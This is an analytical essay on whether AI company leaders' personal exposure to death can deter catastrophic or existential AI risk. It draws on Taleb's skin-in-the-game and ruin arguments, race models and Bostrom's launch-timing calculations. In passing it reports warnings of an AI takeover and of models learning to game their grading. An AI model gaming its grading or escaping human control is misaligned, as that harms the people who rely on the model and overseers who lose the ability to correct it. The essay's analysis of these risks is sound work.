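# Limits of skin in the game for catastrophic and existential AI risk

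## What skin in the game is supposed to do

A decision-maker has skin in the game when the harm a decision may cause other people could also fall on the decision-maker. A pilot has it because a crash kills the pilot along with the passengers, while a consultant who recommends a merger and collects the fee whether or not it works out does not. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, made the idea into a rule of ethics and risk management. In *Skin in the Game*, Taleb (2013) told an audience at Stanford that nobody should put others at risk without risking harm to himself.

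Most of Taleb's examples involve harms that somebody survives and can put right, such as a collapsed house or a failed fund. Developers of artificial intelligence may be imposing much larger risks. Some researchers think that AI could cause a disaster too costly for any company to pay for, or even human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Whether the rule still works at that scale depends on what it is supposed to do.

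### Hammurabi's builder

*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) gives the fullest statement of the rule. Taleb and Sandis argue that anyone involved in an action that could harm others, even with a low probability, should have to face some damage too. They call this a heuristic, meaning a rule of thumb that people can apply without first settling the ethics or the odds. It works alongside any moral theory, giving a reason for suspicion when someone uses that theory to justify keeping the gains from a risk while others bear the losses.

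Taleb and Sandis take their leading example from the code of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, which is about 3,800 years old. Under the code, a builder is put to death if a house he built collapses and kills its owner. They call this the best risk-management rule ever, more because of what the builder knows than because of revenge. A builder knows more about the weak points of a house than the client does, and more than an inspector is likely to find out. He can save money on the foundations, where nobody looks, and the house may stand for years. The threat of death gives him a reason not to cut corners, and it doesn't depend on anyone else finding them.

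Assyriologists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether Hammurabi's code was legislation, and many now read it as a work of legal theory. The example illustrates how exposure might affect a builder, but it isn't evidence that Babylonian houses stood up better. Taleb offered his Stanford audience a story about results, which a reader had sent him from Brazil, but he gave no figures. A rule there that forced helicopter engineers to take a half-hour ride once a month, at random, supposedly lowered the crash rate.

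Taleb contrasts the builder with a modern banker, Robert Rubin. Taleb (2019), in *Skin in the Game*, told an audience at Google that Rubin received $120 million over ten years at Citibank, and that the public paid for the losses when the financial crisis came in 2008. This would be a problem even if Rubin did nothing dishonest, because the terms of his job gave him a share of the gains but not of the losses.

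Taleb and Sandis add that the heuristic can work without a regulator. A buyer can refuse to deal with a seller who does not use the product, and a listener can ignore a forecaster who has no money on the forecast. This works for people who have a contract to refuse, but the family next door to a badly built house signed nothing and may still be hurt if it collapses. Economists use the term externality for harm that falls on people other than those who take the action. In such cases, somebody has to impose the exposure from outside, as Hammurabi's law did.

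### Deterrence, filtering and compensation

Exposure can deter people from taking bad risks, remove those who take them, and compensate victims. The Babylonian laws on builders, as translated in the Ancient History Sourcebook, show how these functions differ. Under law 229, which Taleb and Sandis cite, the builder dies if the collapse of a house kills its owner. This deters other builders and removes a bad one from the trade, but it compensates nobody. Under law 230, the builder's son dies if the collapse killed the owner's son. A father may fear that as much as his own death, but he remains free to build. Law 232, which covers ruined goods, is the only one of the three that compensates the victim, because the builder must replace what the collapse destroyed and rebuild the house at his own expense.

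Deterrence means that the agent, the person whose decision creates the risk, takes more care because they fear a loss. The loss has to matter to the agent, but it doesn't have to be the same loss that the victim suffers. Taleb and Sandis cite a discussion in the Babylonian Talmud of what "an eye for an eye" could mean if the offender was already blind. Read literally, the law would let a blind man injure other people's eyes with impunity, so the phrase had to be figurative. Any penalty severe enough to discourage the act will do, such as a surgeon's loss of reputation and future income. They say that loss of reputation is not enough where the gains are larger than the disgrace or where the agent can shift the blame.

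Filtering removes people whom deterrence fails to stop. A driver who wrongly believes he is careful does not slow down for fear of a crash, but a crash eventually takes him off the road. Taleb and Sandis borrow a distinction between "crooks of randomness", who hide risks on purpose, and people whom randomness has fooled. Exposure stops the crooks in the short term, because they know what they are hiding, but stops the fools only in the long term, by forcing them out. Taleb argues in his 2018 book, in a passage quoted in Kling's *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, that individuals learn little even from their own mistakes. Instead, the system learns by keeping those less prone to a class of mistake and eliminating the rest.

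Skin in the game filters out incompetent people only after someone gets hurt. At Google, Taleb asked what happens to pilots who only pretend to be experts. A listener answered that they die, and Taleb added that their passengers die too. Aviation can absorb these losses because other pilots and passengers remain, and those passengers fly with the surviving pilots, who may be better. Filtering therefore needs survivors, and each mistake must be small enough, compared with the whole system, that the system can go on. Taleb acknowledges this condition in another passage that Kling quotes, where he writes that a society that lets imbalances build up without skin in the game will eventually blow up and repair itself that way, "if it survives."

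Compensation means that the agent pays the victim. Taleb and Sandis allow for it when they say that damages can be "converted" into money, although they are interested in the payment mostly because it hurts the payer. The owner of a ruined house needs the money itself. Compensation is possible only if the agent has assets left after the harm and a victim or an heir is alive to receive them. A builder with no savings, for example, can promise to rebuild a family's house but be unable to pay for the work.

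### A hidden loss in numbers

Much of the paper concerns tail risk, the risk of rare and extreme outcomes. Such risks are easy to hide, and an agent may want to hide them. Suppose an investment strategy earns 1 unit a year in 99 years out of 100 and loses 200 units in the remaining year. Over a typical century it earns 99 units and loses 200, an average loss of 1.01 units a year. No owner who understood the strategy would want it, but an agent who takes 20% of the gains would earn 0.2 units in each good year and so has a reason to hide the risk from the owner.

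| | In a good year | In the bad year | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strategy as a whole | +1 | −200 | −1.01 |
| Agent with 20% of gains, no losses | +0.2 | 0 | +0.198 |
| Agent with 20% of gains and losses | +0.2 | −40 | −0.202 |

The agent who bears no losses earns 0.198 a year from a strategy that destroys value. This agent would turn down an honest alternative that reliably earned 0.5 a year, because 20% of 0.5 is only 0.1. The agent who also bears 20% of the losses prefers the honest alternative, as the owner does.

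Watching the results will not help the owner much. An owner who checks after ten years has about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of seeing ten good years in a row.

Taleb and Sandis derive the general case. Let F be the probability of a good period, and suppose that the agent's pay stops at the first loss. The agent's expected total pay is then approximately

share of gains × average gain in a good period × F / (1 − F)

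With the numbers above, this is 0.2 × 1 × 99, or 19.8. The formula does not include the size of the loss. If the bad year costs 2,000 instead of 200, the strategy loses 19.01 a year on average, but the agent's expected pay does not change. An agent on these terms gains by making the loss rarer and has no reason to care if it also gets bigger.

Success then makes things worse, because people give more money to someone with a good record. Taleb and Sandis model this by letting the sums at risk grow as long as the agent keeps winning. For an agent who succeeds in nine periods out of ten, the multiplier on expected pay is 5.47 when the sums stay constant and 445.59 when they grow at a rate of 0.3 per period. Their example is IndyMac, an American lender that kept increasing its risks until it failed in the subprime crisis.

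The problem is most severe where the distribution of outcomes has fat tails, meaning that one extreme event can outweigh all the others combined. In one such distribution that Taleb and Sandis examine, more than 90% of outcomes are better than the true average, so experience is a poor guide even for an honest observer.

The last row of the table assumes that the agent can pay 40 in the bad year. An agent with less than 19.8 to lose still comes out ahead on average, because the good years add 0.198 to the average and a one-in-a-hundred loss of 19.8 would cancel exactly that gain. So the damage an agent faces must be large enough to outweigh the gains, not just "some damage", in the paper's phrase. Taleb and Sandis accept this for fund managers, who in their view have too little skin in the game unless a blow-up would leave them worse off overall.

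### Two limits that the paper admits

Taleb and Sandis call the heuristic necessary but concede that it is perhaps not sufficient. In a footnote, they cite the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, who found that some overconfident chief executives tie up a great deal of their own wealth in their companies. Taleb and Sandis accept that such people take more risk as a result. These executives believe the bet is good, so a larger stake looks to them like a larger reward. The threat of loss therefore does little to deter them, and filtering removes them only after the loss has happened.

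This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. Hammurabi's builder knows that the foundations are bad. Skin in the game works best against that kind of concealment, where the agent has the information but lacks the motive to act on it. When the agent is sincerely wrong, or nobody knows the odds, exposure to the downside motivates the agent without supplying the missing knowledge.

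The other limit concerns scale. For most products the heuristic is flexible. The maker of a cancer drug, for example, does not have to take it unless he falls ill. Where the risks are systemic, meaning that they threaten a whole system and not just some of its members, Taleb and Sandis say that the rule is "far more rigid" and that a certain class of people should never take some decisions at all, though they do not say which decisions or which people. This rule forbids the decision, whereas the heuristic would let someone take it and bear part of the harm. Elsewhere they advise that where nobody can enforce skin in the game, society should change the system so that errors do less damage, and they hold that the acceptable probability of a disaster shrinks as the disaster grows. Taleb and Sandis therefore did not expect exposure alone to deal with ruin, a loss from which the sufferer cannot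 recover.

### Local harm, catastrophe and extinction

A collapsed house is a local harm. The neighbours survive, a court can sit, and a builder of ordinary means might cover the damage, so all three functions could work. This report uses "catastrophe" to mean harm that far exceeds what the responsible company could pay but leaves survivors and possibly working courts. Compensation then falls short, and deterrence weakens because the company can lose only what it has. The survivors can still shut the company down and learn from what it did. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Extinction leaves nobody to compensate or to learn, so only deterrence remains, and it has to work beforehand on decision-makers who would die with everyone else.

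AI is thought capable of both. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. The worry is that such training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano meant by a takeover that AI systems would be in charge and people would be powerless to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that human self-determination would end even if they did not. Mass death would be at least a catastrophe, and a permanent loss of control would count as existential even if billions of people survived. Christiano put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if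 development continues as fast as possible. That is one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check it against. But AI companies have begun to put the same danger in writing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its October 2026 prospectus.

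## Why the risk of ruin calls for a different rule

Taleb and Sandis wrote in 2013 that some people should never take certain decisions, without saying which ones. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) offered a test in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to public health or the environment until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. They call this a non-naive precautionary principle because they confine it to risks of systemic ruin. For other risks, they recommend weighing costs against benefits in the usual way.

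### Harm and ruin

A gambler who loses half his money may win it back, but one who loses all of it and cannot borrow has to stop playing for good. Mathematicians call such a state an absorbing barrier, because a process that enters it cannot leave.

Taleb and colleagues think ruin differs in kind from other harm, partly because harm tends to grow faster than its cause. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. They argue that destroying a whole system is likewise more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. Ruin is also permanent, and they measure harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts, so the harm of ruin is infinite. Any chance of ruin above zero then outweighs any finite gain.

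Their other argument doesn't need infinity. If each exposure carries the same independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of ruin is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in 10,000, the risk looks negligible at first and ends as a near-certainty.

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| About 46,000 | 99% |

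Someone who accepts a risk of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept the next small one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

Different risks also add up. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) gives the example of someone who rides a motorcycle, smokes, flies a private propeller plane and joins the mafia. Such a person will almost certainly die early. Taleb proposes judging a risk by how much it would shorten the life expectancy of a person, firm or species that kept taking it. For example, a species whose only danger was a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year would last 10,000 years on average.

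### Which risks the rule covers

Taleb and colleagues sort risks by two properties. The first is whether outcomes have thin or fat tails. Human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, while wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion. The second is whether the harm stays local or can spread through a whole system.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
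|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, but calculate the risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Apply the precautionary principle |

The two properties often go together, because one failure can set off others when the parts of a system are connected. Before the financial crash of 2008, banks had become more dependent on one another, while two decades of calm data made the system look stable. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can often tell from such connections whether harm could spread, even if they can't tell what would start it or how likely it is.

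For risks in the bottom right-hand cell, the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the action. Opponents don't have to demonstrate harm, because proof that an action causes ruin would arrive too late to use. Doubt about the scientific models is also a reason for caution. More uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and the extra chance of a very good outcome cannot make up for ruin. Taleb put this more simply at Google, saying that a passenger who doesn't know whether a plane is robust doesn't get on it.

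The group tested this scheme on nuclear energy and genetically modified organisms (GMOs). A reactor accident can do enormous damage, but scientists have studied radiation, meltdowns and waste at length, and the harm from local use is far smaller than global. Taleb and colleagues therefore leave small amounts of nuclear energy to cost-benefit analysis, and would invoke the precautionary principle only for large amounts. Modified crops, by contrast, can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers also grow them over huge areas. In 2014 they made up almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soy in the United States. Traditional breeders change crops too, but the group argues that they do so slowly and locally, so that a harmful variety dies out before it spreads. (Taleb disclosed that a nuclear industry body had paid him for lecturing in 2011.)

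This classification of GMOs is less convincing than the distinction behind it. Evidence that a modified plant can spread does not show that its spread could ruin the food supply. Some of the studies the group cites, such as those on toxins in mothers' blood, concern health harms that would fall well short of ruin. On his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with the paper that risks that strike everyone together should be treated differently from risks such as car crashes. But he distrusted appeals to the burden of proof and to near-certainty, because people who make them tend to examine only one side of a bet.

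### Humanity as a single gambler

Skin in the game filters out bad pilots because other pilots survive them. Taleb's casino example shows why this filter fails for extinction. If 100 people visit a casino and the 28th goes broke, the 29th can still play. If one person visits the casino on 100 days and goes broke on day 28, that person cannot play on day 29. An average across many gamblers is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to one gambler over time.

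Pilots are like the 100 gamblers, and humanity is like the single gambler. A decision that causes extinction removes the reckless person who made it, but it also removes the careful people who might have taken over, and nobody is left to learn from the mistake. Taleb and colleagues point out that when a pedestrian dies crossing the road, other people may take more care. In their words, "local failure serves as information for improvement. Global failure does not." People usually prepare for a disaster only after they have seen one, a habit that guarantees extinction when the disaster means ruin.

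Until ruin happens, a careless developer will probably have the same clean record as a careful one. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, there is a 90.5% chance that nothing goes wrong in 1,000 exposures. Treating such a record as proof of safety is a mistake that Taleb and colleagues call the Russian roulette fallacy. At that level of risk, a clean record would become surprising only after about 30,000 exposures, when its probability falls below 5%. If each new generation of AI models counts as one exposure, nobody will ever have a record that long.

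Fear of dying with everyone else may still deter a decision-maker beforehand, but one's own death is a poor measure of collective ruin. In *Skin in the Game*, Taleb ranks the layers at which a risk can fall. According to *Po nan Jwèt la*, Manifold's review of the book, family and friends rank below the tribe and extended tribe, which rank below humanity, and the ecosystem is at the top. Taleb gives a similar ranking in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, where he writes that an individual's death is not the worst case. It is worse if the person's family, friends and pets die too, because together they have more years of life to lose.

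Taleb and colleagues add that every human life ends anyway, whereas a society should try to make its systems "as close to immortal as possible." They call equating a risk to one's own life with a risk to civilisation "an inappropriate ego trip." A person who dies in an extinction therefore bears only a tiny part of the loss.

Risks that are small for each decision-maker can add up to a large combined risk. Suppose 1,000 decision-makers, one after another, each take ten exposures with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin. Each runs about a 0.1% risk of dying from their own decisions, which many people would accept for a large enough reward. Together they take 10,000 exposures, and the ruin formula gives a 63% chance of ruin.

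Exposure may still be useful for smaller disasters. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read suggests that people in authority who make incautious forecasts should have skin in the game. He discusses the Italian seismologists convicted over the L'Aquila earthquake. As he understands it, they were convicted for reassuring the public without enough hedging, not for failing to predict the earthquake. An appeal court overturned six of the seven convictions. Read doesn't dispute that decision, but he thinks the trial might make other scientists more careful. It could do so only because prosecutors, judges and other scientists survived the earthquake.

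### When small risks do not add up to certain ruin

The formula assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If the first exposure instead carries a 10% risk and the risk halves at each later exposure, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total chance of ruin stays below about 19%, however many exposures follow.

The risks have to shrink fast enough, though. If they fall from 10% to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, so that the hundredth exposure carries a hundredth of the original risk, the chance of ruin is 53% after 1,000 exposures and 76% after a million, and it keeps climbing towards 100%. In general, ruin is eventually certain if the sum of the independent risks grows without limit. There is some chance of surviving for ever if the sum is finite and no single risk is 100%.

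So Taleb and colleagues are wrong to treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable" without saying how the risk changes. An AI developer could reply that the first powerful systems are the most dangerous and that each generation will help make the next one safer. That may be true, but it would not make the first step acceptable, because in the halving example more than half of the 19% total risk comes from the first exposure. The developer would also need some reason to think that the risk is falling, and the absence of a disaster so far is very weak evidence for that.

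If somebody takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once and never takes another, the chance of ruin remains 1 in 10,000. The group answers that whatever makes one such gamble seem reasonable will make the next one seem reasonable too. This argument works well against a policy, such as training a larger model every year, because the case for this year's model will probably apply again next year. It works less well against an action that people have no reason to repeat.

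### Infinite costs and the risks of doing nothing

The claim that ruin is infinitely bad is more problematic because it makes any nonzero chance of ruin decisive. A one-in-a-trillion risk would count as much as a one-in-ten risk. Critics have long objected that a precautionary principle of this kind would forbid almost everything, including crossing the road.

Taleb and colleagues call this complaint the paralysis fallacy. People look before they cross the road, and a pedestrian's mistake neither spreads to others nor endangers humanity. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, make the related point that the risk to a group can be extreme when the risk to each individual is low, or the other way round. They count pandemics among the few risks that society must stop early. These points answer the complaint about crossing the road, but they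 don't deal with actions that have a minute chance of ending humanity.

Taleb and colleagues say that some risks are "practically of probability zero", because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. Read adds that nobody needs to guard against mad threats, such as a vengeful Giant Pumpkin. He draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that doubt itself needs grounds, and accepts that telling a mad threat from a credible one takes judgement, not an algorithm. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't fit with treating ruin as an infinite loss. Setting a threat aside as too improbable means applying a threshold, and if the loss is infinite, no probability above zero is small enough to ignore. Taleb and colleagues even say that a probability expected to be zero leads to infinities if there is any uncertainty about it.

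Their own formula gives a reason to doubt that the loss from ruin is infinite. If humanity faces even a small constant risk each year from other causes, its expected future is finite, and so is the expected loss from ending it early. One of Gelman's readers similarly objected that the total wellbeing of everyone who could ever live is probably bounded, so ruin ends further gains but the loss is finite.

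The group can get most of what it wants by assuming a very large but finite loss. Writing about AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price proposes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. A 1 in 10,000 chance amounts to 800,000, and a one in a trillion chance to less than one hundredth of a death. Similarly, Fortune (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction is unacceptable. Neither view requires an infinite loss, and people can use Price's rule to distinguish serious risks from far-fetched ones.

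Doing nothing may be dangerous too. A commenter on Gelman's post recalled that Jon Baron had called the precautionary principle an example of omission bias, the habit of judging harm from action more severely than harm from inaction, and wondered whether the benefits of GMOs might also be infinite, or at least very large. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach argues similarly about AI. According to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*, he thinks threats such as climate change and supervolcanoes are more likely to end humanity than a runaway algorithm, and is more afraid that people will not build AI. Nick Bostrom's comparison of advanced AI with risky surgery for a fatal condition has the same structure. If both building AI and not building it carry some chance of ruin, both have infinite expected harm by the group's reasoning, so the rule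 gives no way to choose between them and someone has to compare the probabilities.

Taleb and colleagues faced a version of this objection from people who said the world needs GMOs to prevent famine. They compared this argument to urging the poor to play Russian roulette, and pointed to safer remedies, such as turning less American corn into ethanol. They also prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new technology to fix it, since the technology may bring its own systemic risks. Read applies precaution to inaction as well as action, and wants people to look for a third option when the first two are dangerous. The Oxford Martin School's notice for one of his talks, *The Precautionary Principle reworked* (2016), mentions one exception, for "a genuine triage situation", and links it to cost-benefit calculation.

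These replies work when there is a safer way to get the same benefit, as there probably is for hunger. Otherwise, we have to compare the probabilities. For AI, much depends on how dangerous it would be to wait. Humanity's long survival suggests that the yearly risk from supervolcanoes is very low, so waiting a decade would add little of that risk. But our past survival is not evidence that new, man-made threats are similarly unlikely.

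### What the authors have said about AI

The 2014 paper applies its rule to modified crops and nuclear energy, not to AI. Of the five authors, Read has discussed AI takeover most directly, and he played it down. In his undated paper on the climate crisis, he wrote that he was "less bothered than some" by the prospect of AI eliminating humanity. He expected that either humanity would deliberately reduce its environmental impact or climate change would cause a collapse, and that either would halt the technology before it became that dangerous, though he would not want to gamble too much on this. His forecast depends on one of these happening first, which is hard to reconcile with Paul Christiano's warning in November 2026 of a possible AI takeover within three years.

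Read later sounded more worried. In the abstract of a keynote talk, Read referred to "the insanity of a world in which AI is largely unregulated" and pointed towards policy action and political contestation. Calling for regulation is compatible with the ruin rule, but much weaker than demanding that developers stop until they can show near-certain safety.

Taleb's warnings about AI in February 2026 were about money. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* (2026), he told Bloomberg that investors were overestimating how long the leading AI companies could stay ahead, and that some software companies might go bankrupt. He advised investors to hedge against the tail risk of a fall in share prices, which would ruin some of them, but which everyone else would survive and could learn from.

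## Whether lab leaders who would die too have enough at stake

If AI causes human extinction, the people who built it will die too, along with their families, friends and staff. The leaders of AI companies may therefore seem to have as much skin in the game as anyone could ask for. No fine is a worse penalty than death, which AI developers face even without a law like the one Hammurabi used to threaten builders.

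Barnes's *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a guide for philanthropists, compared AI companies to chemical companies that keep the profits from polluting rivers while the public bears the costs. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, replied in a comment that developers bear an existential risk along with everyone else, so it is unclear why fully rational and informed developers would race dangerously. He accepted that AI has externalities, as any technology does, but thought the main danger was that its long-term effects are hard to predict. A tax on AI development would suit the problem of externalities, while the difficulty of prediction calls for research into what AI will do. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, was blunter, saying "If it's dangerous, we won't build it" in a debate about extinction that *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes.

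Having a family might make the motive stronger. Smith (2025), in *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now*, reports that many people told Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that having a child would help him make better decisions for humanity. Altman answered that he had really wanted to get it right before becoming a father, and still did.

Economists also find that self-interest should be a strong motive for reducing AI risk. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, describes a model by the economist Charles Jones. In the model's baseline version, people who care only about themselves should want society to spend more than 8% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk. But that is what everyone together should pay for safety that protects everyone, and a single leader has much weaker reasons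 to pay for it.

### One leader's share of the loss

Suppose a rich leader would pay up to $100 million to cut their own risk of death by one percentage point. A safety measure would cut everyone's risk by that much but cost the leader $500 million in lost share value. A leader who cares only about their own survival and wealth will skip it. If each of the other 8 billion people would pay just $100 for the same reduction, the measure is worth $800 billion to them, or 1,600 times its cost to the leader.

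This leader fears death and still takes too much risk. A $500 million fine for skipping the measure would change the decision, so a fine can add to the motive for care even when the leader would die too. The fine would have to come before any catastrophe that left no one to collect it.

Leaders don't have to be selfish to accept a risk of extinction. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, imagines someone who must either deploy the largest model so far or cancel the project. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They care a lot about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about their career. A 1% risk to humanity therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, and cancelling would harm their career more than that.

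### How long a selfish leader would wait

Leaders can also delay a launch while researchers make the system safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines how long people should wait before launching AI far more capable than humans. It cites an earlier model by Binder (2021) with the same basic trade-off, in which waiting lowers the risk from AI but people may die of something else while they wait.

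Let x be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a rate d per year. Let h be the background death rate, the yearly chance of dying if nobody launches. For each year of waiting, the risk from AI falls by about d × x. The price is h × (1 − x), the chance of dying from something else when the launch would have gone well. Waiting therefore improves the chance of survival only while

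d × x > h × (1 − x), or x > h / (h + d)

This assumes that a successful launch removes the background risk. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls at 10% a year, the rule gives these results:

| Whose survival counts | Background death rate per year | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a species | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| One person | 1% | 9% | 8 years |
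| One person with 40 years left on average | 2.5% | 20% | None |

The background rate for humanity, equivalent to a nearly 10% risk of extinction per century, is an assumption. With these numbers, a leader with a 1% yearly chance of dying would launch 22 years earlier than would be best for humanity, when the risk is about nine times as high. The leader would be acting rationally and with full information, as Barnett's argument requires.

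The gap depends on the leader's age. A healthy 40-year-old has a yearly death rate of roughly 0.2%, which would give a threshold of about 2%, not far from humanity's. But that rate rises with age, so a long wait is worse for the leader than the simple rule suggests. Bostrom points out that old and sick people gain most from an early launch. He also doubts that love of family changes much on average, because people who want to protect their children may also have ageing parents who would not survive a long wait.

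Bostrom's most striking result compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

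Raising life expectancy does not make such a risk acceptable. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His models that account for such caution recommend waiting longer, though usually not dramatically longer. In a footnote, he says that the risk figure can also stand for the expected share of people killed. The calculation would then give the same result if a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life, which most people would find monstrous.

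*Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, attacks Bostrom's paper. Häggström thinks most people would dismiss the idea of risking an AI apocalypse for a 1,000-year life, whatever the odds. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse, because Bostrom can answer any objection to the reckless conclusion by saying he was only working out what follows if we count existing people alone.

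Häggström is right that we can't use this calculation to decide whether to launch. But it's a good guide to what a leader personally has at stake, because a leader who dies loses only their own remaining years. A leader who is careful with their own life could still launch at a risk that most of humanity would refuse.

Much also depends on how quickly waiting makes AI safer. Barnett discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). They agreed that, for people who mostly care about those now alive, a one-year pause is worth it only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, because about 0.7% of people die each year. Although they faced the same danger and accepted the same rule, they disagreed about whether to wait. Kokotajlo expected a pause around the arrival of human-level AI to reduce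 the risk by at least ten points. Barnett was open to a pause but sceptical of the ways people said it would help.

### When stopping alone changes little

Several companies are building similar systems, so no single leader controls whether anyone launches. Suppose a leader thinks the risk of extinction is 20%, and that it would still be 19% if their company stopped. Stopping would then reduce the leader's risk of death by one percentage point instead of 20, so the personal deterrent is one-twentieth as strong as it would be if the leader controlled the outcome.

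Suppose there are five such leaders, and each would accept two extra points of risk for the money and influence that come from staying in the race. None will quit on their own, because one departure removes only one point of risk. If all five quit together and nobody replaced them, all 20 points would disappear, and each leader would consider the sacrifice worthwhile.

Elon Musk had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he joined the race to build it. In June 2025, he said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not," and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think such reasoning is one reason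 most labs continue, but not the main one.

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually favours free markets, argues that competition could keep everyone building AI even if they all recognised that they were pushing humanity towards extinction. This reasoning fits ordinary staff better than chief executives, because a worker who resigns is replaced. One reader objected that chief executives control how the company spends its resources, so their decision to stop would matter more than a worker's. That seems right, especially for a company that is well ahead or whose decision to stop might persuade others. If stopping would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, the leader has half the deterrent they would have if stopping removed the risk entirely. But nobody knows how much stopping would cut the risk, and a leader who wants to carry on has a reason to guess low.

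In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) show how the desire to win a race can outweigh the fear of a shared disaster. In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, a safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much the team hates losing.

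Suppose the leading team is ahead by a margin L, and both teams know it. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety below s − L. Winning that way is worth at most s − L to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore stay ahead without provoking the rival only if

s − L ≤ (1 − e) × s, or s ≤ L / e

With a lead of 0.1, the result depends heavily on how much the teams hate losing:

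| Value of e | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Both teams have full skin in the game, since they lose everything in a disaster, but they may still run a 90% risk of one. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by gambling. The model leaves out treaties, regulators and leaders who change their minds, so its percentages are not forecasts. But it shows that fear of disaster protects people only if the teams fear disaster much more than losing to a rival.

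### Leaders who think they are safe

AI leaders who don't believe they are in danger are as hard to deter as the overconfident executives whom Taleb and Sandis mention. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of inventors and scientists who harmed themselves with their own work. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury during his alchemy experiments. Thomas Midgley, who insisted that leaded petrol was safe, gave himself lead poisoning. These cases show that intelligent people with a great deal to lose can be wrong about their own safety. We can't tell from them how often personal risk fails to make people careful, because nobody has counted the inventors who stayed safe because they were afraid.

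Many AI leaders say they see the danger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. His estimate may include disasters that some people would survive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when asked about the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these figures with the target in bridge engineering, which is less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years.

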